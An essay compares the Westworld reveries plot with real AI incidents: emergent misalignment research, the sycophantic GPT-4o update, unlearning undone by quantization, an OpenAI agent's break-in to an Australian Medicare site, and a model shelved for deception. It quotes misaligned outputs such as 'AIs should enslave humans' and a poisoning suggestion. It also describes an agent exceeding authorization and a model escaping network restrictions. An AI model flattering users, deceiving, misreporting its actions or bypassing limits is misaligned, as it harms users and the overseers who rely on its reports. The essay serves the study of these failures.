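Organizations concerned with the dangers of technology also ran articles on the series, with headlines that treat consciousness as part of the problem. *Westworld Op-Ed* (Conn, 2016), written for the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, has the headline "Are Conscious AI Dangerous?" The Lifeboat Foundation reposted *Westworld Is Strikingly Real*, which is subtitled "AI Could Be Conscious and Unpredictable".

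HuffPost's *Dreaming in "Westworld"*, a contributor's post, makes the boldest claim for the reveries, calling them sparks that "ignite the explosion of consciousness within the hosts". It credits the reveries to Arnold and leaves out Ford's update and its botched release. *The Philosophy of Westworld* calls Dolores's software updates an interesting subject but sets them aside to discuss what she experiences.

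Interactive fiction designer Emily Short looks more closely at the mechanism. In *These Violent Delights* (2016), she describes the reveries as roughly what game designers call idle animations, the small movements a character makes between scripted events, with emotion drawn from a past event. She accepts that they later become a building block of consciousness "in some fashion", but complains that the series largely stops explaining how.

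Short also thinks the hosts have little in common with the AI of 2016. Their personalities seem to be mostly hand-written, while the impressive systems of the time got their behavior from very large datasets. One of her examples is word2vec, a program that learned how words are related from millions of words of text and picked up sexist assumptions about doctors and nurses. Bernard can trace a fault to code that Ford wrote, but an engineer couldn't trace word2vec's sexism to any such line of code.

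### Since the arrival of chatbots

Later writers had better material for a comparison. Companies now change the behavior of widely used chatbots with updates, and in April 2024 OpenAI launched a memory feature that lets ChatGPT start a conversation with what it has already learned about the user's preferences and projects. It would be natural to compare Dolores with an assistant that used to start from scratch and now remembers.

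But it is hard to find published comparisons between the reveries and chatbots' memory features, changes in chatbots' behavior after an update, or AI agents that exceed their instructions. Two pieces from these years discuss the reveries at some length, but neither makes any of these comparisons.

In a June 2023 review of the first episode for Mind Matters, Varner suspects that Ford's update doesn't fully explain the breakdowns, since a fly seems to set off one and a photograph another. But his main question is how a robot could become conscious, and he doesn't mention chatbots.

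A blog post of March 31, 2025, *Consciousness part 2*, comes closer. The previous post in its series had asked Meta's language model Llama 3.2 what it was like to spring into consciousness, and it had answered in generalities. The 2025 post discusses Jonathan Nolan's interest in memory and interprets the reveries as Ford's hidden attempt to give the hosts memory so that they might become conscious. It mentions AI agents only to note that researchers no longer keep their systems off the internet, which the inventor in *Person of Interest* tried to do. The post mentions a language model, agents and the reveries within a few paragraphs of one another, but it doesn't consider whether an update could do to a chatbot what Ford's did to the hosts.

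ChatGPT's memory would be an imperfect match for the reveries, because OpenAI announced it as a memory feature and Ford did not present the reveries that way. A closer parallel would be an update that let a chatbot draw on conversations its user had deleted.

### Arguing from an invented outcome

The season's story, in which a company releases an untested update and people die, is fiction, so it can't serve as a case history. Nolan and Joy could have had thirty hosts break down in the first episode, or none, and real updates would fail just as often.

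Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made the general objection to using fiction as evidence nine years before the series. When he raised the subject of AI, people kept bringing up *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argues that although these people don't believe the films, they reason as if the events had happened on some other planet, and treat them as "an illustrative historical case". This reasoning fails statistically, according to a summary reposted by MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, because writers invent and select events to suit a story, so the events are not a representative sample of anything.

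Yudkowsky adds that a story can't leave its details as probabilities. He jokes about a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. An author has to choose one weapon and one ending, and the reader then remembers all the choices as a single package.

The reveries story has five steps: an update reaches data that the engineers thought was out of reach, the tests miss this, the machine acts on the data, it becomes conscious, and it turns on people. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance of all five is then 1/2^5, or about 3%, while the chance of the first two is 25%. A viewer who has watched all five happen to Dolores may find the whole sequence about as believable as the first two steps.

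The essay's other complaint is that a film can choose the question for people before they have thought about the subject. Picking one possibility out of 2^100 takes 100 bits of information, each of which halves the number left. After 98 bits, only four possibilities remain, so nearly all the work is in narrowing the field to those four. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that work. So has someone who starts with whether an update could wake a chatbot the way the reveries woke Dolores.

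In *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010), Wei Dai replies that a story can provide insight even if it provides hardly any evidence. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would already have thought of every possibility, so it would gain nothing from fiction. People have limited time and imagination, so a story may introduce them to a possibility that they should already have given some weight. Dai accepts that films can distract people, and asks whether readers can learn to pick out the insights.

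A commenter on Dai's post objects that people should get such ideas from serious analysis of what could happen, because storytellers choose settings to entertain. Serious analysis would be a better source where it exists, but an engineer who gets a useful idea from television can still analyze it properly afterwards.

The useful idea in the reveries is that a system may keep information it appears to have lost, and that a change made for some other purpose may restore access to it. A company could take this idea from *Westworld* and test it on its own assistant. Before an update, engineers could give the assistant fifty random six-digit codes, delete them in the usual way, and check that it can no longer produce them. They would then install the update and ask again. The chance of guessing a particular code in one try is one in a million, so even one correct answer would be strong evidence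 that the update had restored something.

Some researchers already use fiction as a source of test questions. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) draws on 824 works, most of them science fiction, to examine how AI models that control robots would behave. In the film *WALL-E*, for example, a robot built to dispose of trash finds a living seedling, and the researchers ask what a robot controlled by a modern AI model would have done. The answer can reveal how a model weighs conflicting goals, even if the film is a poor forecast.

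### What the awakening plot leaves out

Even people who use the series only as a source of questions may end up asking the wrong ones. Before seeing it, Short told a journalist that art about AI consciousness is often really about other things, such as people who feel entitled to the labor of others, or the governments and corporations that already behave like half-programmed beings. Watching the season didn't change her mind. She points out that the park depends on thousands of employees who could never afford to visit it, and that the series hardly treats this as a problem compared with the inequality between humans and hosts.

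A reader commenting on her review interprets the hosts as a metaphor for workers, who have to cut themselves off from the brutality of their working lives to carry on, which would make the memory purge a labor policy. Literary scholars have also asked whether the story of awakening machines hides the systems that people are caught in.

This criticism applies well to the update. A viewer focused on whether Dolores is conscious may not ask why Ford could add code that nobody reviewed, or why the head of safety was smuggling data for the board. These would have been serious faults even if the hosts had not been conscious. Concentrating on the malfunction also draws attention away from other risks. *Westworld and the dangers of artificial people* (2022), a blog post about the fourth season, suggests that the technology might pose "a more gradual and insidious danger" if it worked exactly as designed.

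The reviewers mostly chose to write about consciousness, and the series is only partly to blame. It devotes many scenes to Theresa, Hale and the board's plans, which would give a writer plenty of material on how companies handle faulty software.

### Surprise without consciousness

The season suggests both that an update can change a system's behavior in ways its makers did not expect and that recovering lost memories can make a machine conscious. Because the same hosts seem to illustrate both claims, a viewer can easily take evidence for the first as evidence for the second.

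A car's navigation system could illustrate just the unexpected effects of an update. Suppose an update restores addresses that the driver deleted, and the car starts directing her to her old apartment. It is using the recovered information in an unplanned way, but nobody would conclude that it misses the apartment.

Consciousness doesn't seem to require a continuous record of the past, either. People with severe amnesia may be unable to keep new memories for more than a few minutes, yet they are plainly conscious. This makes it doubtful that a nightly memory purge would be enough to keep a host unconscious, though it doesn't prove that a mind could do without memory altogether, because people with amnesia usually retain some older memories.

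The two claims also need different evidence. Engineers can show that an update changed a system's behavior by comparing what it did before and after, much as Elsie did when she checked Walter's victims against his history. Showing that the update made Walter conscious would require a theory of consciousness, and philosophers don't agree on which to use. Novella mentions David Chalmers's argument that a machine could do everything people do without experiencing anything. Novella thinks Chalmers is wrong, but they couldn't settle their disagreement by watching how a host behaves.

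Treating the claims as one can also make people too relaxed. Walter's rampage would have been just as dangerous if he had felt nothing, but a manager who is sure that software can't be conscious may dismiss the reveries as fantasy and conclude that small updates don't need careful testing.

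## Real model updates compared with the story

Researchers and companies have documented surprises in real AI models, and each main part of the reveries story has a rough counterpart among them. The researchers and companies did not make the comparisons with the park themselves.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically in small steps, without an engineer choosing each one, until the model's output resembles a set of examples. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to help it read X-rays. Engineers generally expect fine-tuning to change how the model does that task and little else.

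Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues found an exception. They posted their results in February 2025, and *Nature* published them in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, on 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for code with an answer that contained a security hole, and none mentioned the hole.

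According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But about 20% of its answers to selected questions unrelated to code were hostile or harmful, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. When the researchers asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model replied that AIs should enslave humans. When they wrote that they had had enough of their husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. The team called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned AI system acts against the values or intentions of the people it is supposed to serve.

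Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that the discovery was an accident. The researchers had been studying how well models can describe their own habits. They asked the fine-tuned model to rate the security of its code and its own alignment out of 100, and it answered 15 and 40. To check, they asked it for a napalm recipe, but it refused. The hostile answers appeared only when they asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. A tester who had stopped at the napalm recipe would have passed the model, much as Stubbs passed Dolores.

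On a larger set of questions, the rate was 5.9%. If every question carried that risk independently, a tester who asked ten of them would have a 0.941^10, or about 54%, chance of seeing no bad answer. The tester would have to ask about fifty questions to reduce that chance to 5%. A tester who knew that only the coding examples had changed might not have asked any of these questions, and would then have noticed nothing worse than careless code.

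The effect varied between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave hostile answers less often, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked it for code. The team also produced the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, so it wasn't limited to OpenAI's products.

The controls are the most informative part of the experiment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later paper, summarizes two of them. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so writing code was not the cause. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the examples framed as educational did not produce it either, so the security holes alone were not enough, and it mattered whether the person asking had a good reason to want them. The original researchers also fine-tuned a GPT-4o model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and it gave malicious answers to innocent questions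 much less often than the model trained on insecure code.

### Why narrow training spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) give the best-developed explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first reproduced the effect with other material, generating bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, with 6,000 requests for each. Training GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned, while training it on matching sets of good advice did not.

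To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split its internal activity into about 2.1 million features, recurring patterns that often correspond to something a person can recognize. They picked the thousand features whose activity had risen most after the bad training and turned each one up in the original GPT-4o. Ten of them controlled the misbehavior best. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was active on speech by morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down in the misaligned models made them behave better.

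On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including villains. Training it on bad advice strengthens its tendency to imitate villains, because imitating them makes bad advice more likely. Villains also lie, make threats and seek power, so the model becomes more likely to do those things too.

The main evidence for the account is that turning the feature up or down changes the behavior, so the link is more than a correlation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models whose weights are public. Turning up a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

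Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Before the bad training, they used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each of 822 test prompts was to the training data. After the training, the prompts closest to the data drew the most evil answers. The average correlation between distance and evil was −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When they told a model to act evil, they found no such pattern. They also converted some of the training examples from advice to code or from code to advice while keeping the content, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

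These findings count against a complete change of character, since a model that had become a villain should act like one whatever the question. They count less against a weaker version, in which the villain features exist and the training examples determine which questions activate them. But a result from Li and colleagues is hard to reconcile even with that version. They found the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and when they removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues still described the reason for the spread as contested in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

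How much spreading researchers find also depends on how they measure it. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes fine-tuning on unusual but harmless tastes in art and music. Of 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) met the usual definition of emergent misalignment, slightly more than the 4.0% another team had measured after training on misaligned code. Either harmless data can have the same effect, or the usual test detects odd answers as well as malicious ones. Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways, so they score eight kinds of misbehavior separately.

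The experiments resemble the reveries in that the engineers deliberately changed something narrow, and the system's behavior changed on subjects they had not touched. On the most plausible reading, Ford also made a deliberate change whose effects he could only partly foresee.

Still, Walter was taking revenge when he shot the hosts who had killed him, and the models had nothing to avenge. The reveries gave the hosts a new capability, whereas the fine-tuning made GPT-4o give a villain's answers more often. OpenAI's experiment with the toxic persona feature confirmed that the original model could already produce such answers. Betley's team also trained its models on bad examples in a laboratory and did not release the models to customers.

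In OpenAI's experiments, the fault was surprisingly easy to fix. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The second repair was shallower, because the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Quick repairs deserve some caution. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a model almost at once, but the researchers then found that the good and bad answers differed in length. After they evened out the lengths, the model could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

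OpenAI's researchers also found a possible early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the model still passed the misalignment tests, but the toxic persona feature was already more active. The model began to fail the tests only at higher proportions, around 25% for health advice and 75% for code. When Elsie checked Walter's history, she similarly learned something about him that his behavior had not made clear.

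### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an ordinary product update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT had become sycophantic. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update the following week and published two reports. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and mainly attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated May 2, describes the training and the tests in detail.

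After pretraining and fine-tuning, OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several scoring systems rate them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

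A small change in weighting can change which answer wins. In an invented example, the main score gives an honest but unwelcome answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' feedback gives them 3 and 9. If feedback makes up a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.0 to 6.6. If feedback makes up two fifths, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.0. Neither score has changed, so testing each one separately would not reveal the cause.

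The update went through more checks than Ford's gestures did. OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as well as safety tests that mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Its experts also spent time talking to the model. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version.

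A few of the experts said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

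The park made a similar choice when it sent Dolores back to the ranch despite Elsie's doubts. In both cases, the doubters had noticed something the standard tests missed, and the people in charge took a lack of bad results as evidence that the system was fine.

A larger trial would have helped the park but not OpenAI, whose A/B test measured users' approval. Users often approve of flattery, which was the problem with OpenAI's update, so testing it on more users would only have produced more evidence that people liked it.

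The rollback went fairly smoothly. OpenAI watched the new version over the weekend and by Sunday saw that it was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI replaced the faulty version for everyone, whereas the park examined its hosts one by one and left the update in those that seemed fine. But OpenAI could not take back bad advice that people had already acted on, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

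Because OpenAI expected a subtle change, it didn't announce the update in advance and put too little information in its release notes. The company promised to describe even subtle changes in future and to let problems such as deception or an unreliable personality block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also concluded, "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch," a lesson that applies to Ford's gestures too.

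Memory played a minor part in ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make the sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. Memory mattered much more for Peter Abernathy, whose fear and choice of words both came from his memories.

### When unlearned knowledge returns

The closest real counterpart to the park's purge is machine unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. A company may need it because a model has memorized private details or a copyrighted book, or can give too much help with making weapons. The most dependable method is to retrain the model from scratch without the offending text, much as Hale proposed to rebuild the hosts. This is usually too expensive for a large model, so engineers adjust the existing one.

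They divide the relevant training data into a forget set and a retain set, and then train the model to make the following total as small as possible:

L_forget + α × L_retain

The first term is high when the model still shows knowledge of the forget set, and the second is high when it has become worse at everything else. The number α sets the balance between them. One common method for reducing the first term is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the correct next word in the forget set becomes less likely instead of more likely.

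The trouble comes when somebody compresses the finished model. Many companies do this to save memory, using quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. A 4-bit weight can take at most 16 different values, so the program rounds every weight to the nearest one available. In the scheme that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe, the gap between neighboring values is

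Δ = largest weight in the block ÷ 2^(N − 1)

where N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8. With 4 bits, the gap is 0.8 ÷ 8 = 0.1. If unlearning has moved another weight from 0.32 to 0.33, both the old and the new number round to 0.3, and the compressed model has lost the change. With 8 bits the gap would be only 0.00625, and the two numbers would round to different values.

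If this happens to most of the weights, the compressed model is nearly the same as a compressed copy of the original, including the knowledge engineers had tried to remove. Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. When the method was also designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but had 83% after 4-bit compression. In one case with the novels, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%.

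The methods fail because engineers train the model in very small steps to preserve its other abilities. One standard test of unlearning uses a peak step size, or learning rate, of 0.00001, which is one-thirtieth of the 0.0003 used to train Llama 3 8B originally. Larger steps help the forgetting survive compression, but they can damage the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit the damage by changing only the parts most involved in the forgotten material, but found the results unstable.

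Their paper is from 2024, and later work has confirmed the problem but not removed it. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation in terms of buckets, each containing the original numbers that round to the same value. A change smaller than half a bucket's width will often leave a weight in the same bucket. If a weight is equally likely to be anywhere in a bucket 0.1 wide, a change of 0.01 leaves it in that bucket 90% of the time.

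Real changes can be much smaller than that. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning moves a typical weight in an 8-billion-weight Llama model by about 0.000001, while a bucket in one common 4-bit format is about 0.00084 wide. By the same reckoning, more than 99.8% of the weights would stay in their buckets. When the researchers tried to make this model forget hazardous biology, compression brought back some of the knowledge with every gradient-based method. But scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.07, a much smaller recovery than Zhang's headline figures might suggest. The two experiments used different material and measures, so it would be wrong to quote 83% as a general rate.

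*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) again found that compression restored much of the knowledge that models had unlearned from BBC news articles. The models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the articles before 4-bit compression and about 54% after it. The paper proposed imitating the rounding that compression causes during unlearning, so that the forgetting survives it, and changing only the layers most important for forgetting. This helped only partly: with one method, a score for repeating the forgotten articles word for word rose from 0.3 to 33.2 after compression, and the proposed technique brought it down to 21.8. Plain gradient ascent, which makes no attempt to protect the model's other abilities, still scored zero after compression, but it also scored zero on the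 knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

The closest match to the reveries is a model whose forgotten knowledge returns after compression. The knowledge seems to be gone when engineers test the model, but much of it is still there, and compressing the model for an unrelated reason brings it back. Compression appears to have as little to do with memory as the hosts' gesture of touching a finger to the lip. As with Ford's late addition, the test results apply only to the version before the last change. Engineers can address this by repeating the forgetting tests on the compressed model.

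The mechanism is different, however. Ford's gestures draw on records that the purge had left in place, whereas compression restores knowledge by rounding away the small adjustments that were suppressing it. The restored material is also text and facts from the training data, not experiences. For example, a model that can recite a news article again does not remember the article being removed.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Medicare

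OpenAI published its second report on GPT-4o eight days after it began releasing the update. The company took much longer to tell the Australian government about an incident in June 2026. That incident involved an agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task on its own, rather than an update to a public product. OpenAI was testing the agent internally without the usual safeguards.

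OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read internal program files and settings, and written a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

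TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that 84 days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's notice. OpenAI discovered the incident on August 11, 54 days after the break-in, and took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. The first delay is easier to excuse because the company found the incident during a review of billions of agent runs. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, the company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

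The notice eventually came in an email to an address where members of the public report security problems. It arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, and nobody at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw it until the next afternoon. The agency's staff confirmed the security hole on September 15. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, though a phone call to a senior official could have prevented much of it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken too long and that the form of the notice was also unacceptable.

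The difference from the GPT-4o reports may be partly due to who could see the fault. Millions of users had seen ChatGPT flatter them, so OpenAI had to explain a problem that was already public, whereas only OpenAI had the records of what its agent had done. Two incidents are too few to establish a habit, and a break-in at a foreign government's website takes longer to investigate than a change in tone. Still, the Medicare case is the better test of a company's willingness to disclose, because OpenAI could have stayed silent.

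Like the Australian government, the park's guests and board could learn about the fault only from the people who ran the system. Otherwise, OpenAI behaved better than Ford. It searched old records for trouble, reported what it found and offered to supply evidence, while Ford had Bernard delete records and let a false account of Theresa's death stand. The published emails point to slowness and a poorly chosen address. These are less sinister than a cover-up, but they still left a government unaware for months of a hole in its own system.

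### A release that tests stopped

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of internal test results, whereas no test ever stopped a release in the park. The company had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in these tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorized without asking them first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

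The model had also improved. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a job is finished. These two results may be connected. Users want an agent to keep going when it meets an obstacle, but the obstacle may be a restriction that it has no right to bypass. The Medicare agent had kept going in this way. Jain said it was hard to find the right balance.

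OpenAI compared the new version with the previous one and held back the whole version when it did worse, which was a better method than the park's rule of judging hosts one at a time. The decision also fits the company's promise after the GPT-4o update to let bad behavior block a release, although Jain's published remarks don't connect the two.

The press accounts rest largely on what Jain told the Wall Street Journal. According to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse in two safety evaluations, but the Journal's report did not name them. Without the names and scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far the model fell short of the company's standard or whether that standard was sensible.

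Holding back a release also protects only the people who would have used the product. The public could not use the internal agent that entered the Medicare website. On September 20, 2026, another internal OpenAI model got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The park's protection had a similar gap, since the hosts it had retired to cold storage were among the attackers at the gala.

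### The story and the cases side by side

Engineers update a model by choosing the examples, the scores and the size of the steps, and training then adjusts an enormous number of weights. They don't edit the trained model line by line, the way Bernard could have edited Ford's code. OpenAI could say which training changes had probably made GPT-4o sycophantic, but it couldn't point to a faulty line. The search for the toxic persona feature most resembles Bernard's diagnosis, but the researchers found a pattern of activity that nobody had written.

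The real cases also have much simpler explanations than Ford's update. Users' feedback can reward flattery, rounding can erase a small adjustment, and an agent can pursue a task past its limits, all without a secret plan or a conscious machine. The OpenAI researchers use "persona" to mean a simulated character with consistent traits, not a self inside the model.

| Part of the story | Real case | What matches | What doesn't |
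|---|---|---|---|
| Small gestures change hosts' wider behavior | Emergent misalignment | Training on one narrow task changed answers on unrelated subjects | Researchers used bad examples on purpose, in a laboratory |
| Ford's code goes out without proper checks | GPT-4o update | The tests missed the fault, and doubts did not stop the release | OpenAI tested the update, then replaced it for everyone within days |
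| Purged memories return | Unlearning undone by compression | A change made for another reason restored what had seemed lost | Text and facts return, not experiences |
| Managers hide what they know | Medicare files | Outsiders depended on insiders and learned late | OpenAI reported the incident itself |
| Staff return updated hosts to the park | GPT-6.1 Astra | Both followed internal tests | OpenAI held back the whole version |
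| Bernard traces the fault to Ford's code | GPT-4o update and emergent misalignment | Comparing versions helps to find the cause | Nobody edits a trained model line by line |
| Ford has a hidden plan | All five cases | Nothing | Ordinary training, testing and delay are enough to explain them |
| Dolores becomes conscious | All five cases | Nothing | None of the explanations requires consciousness |
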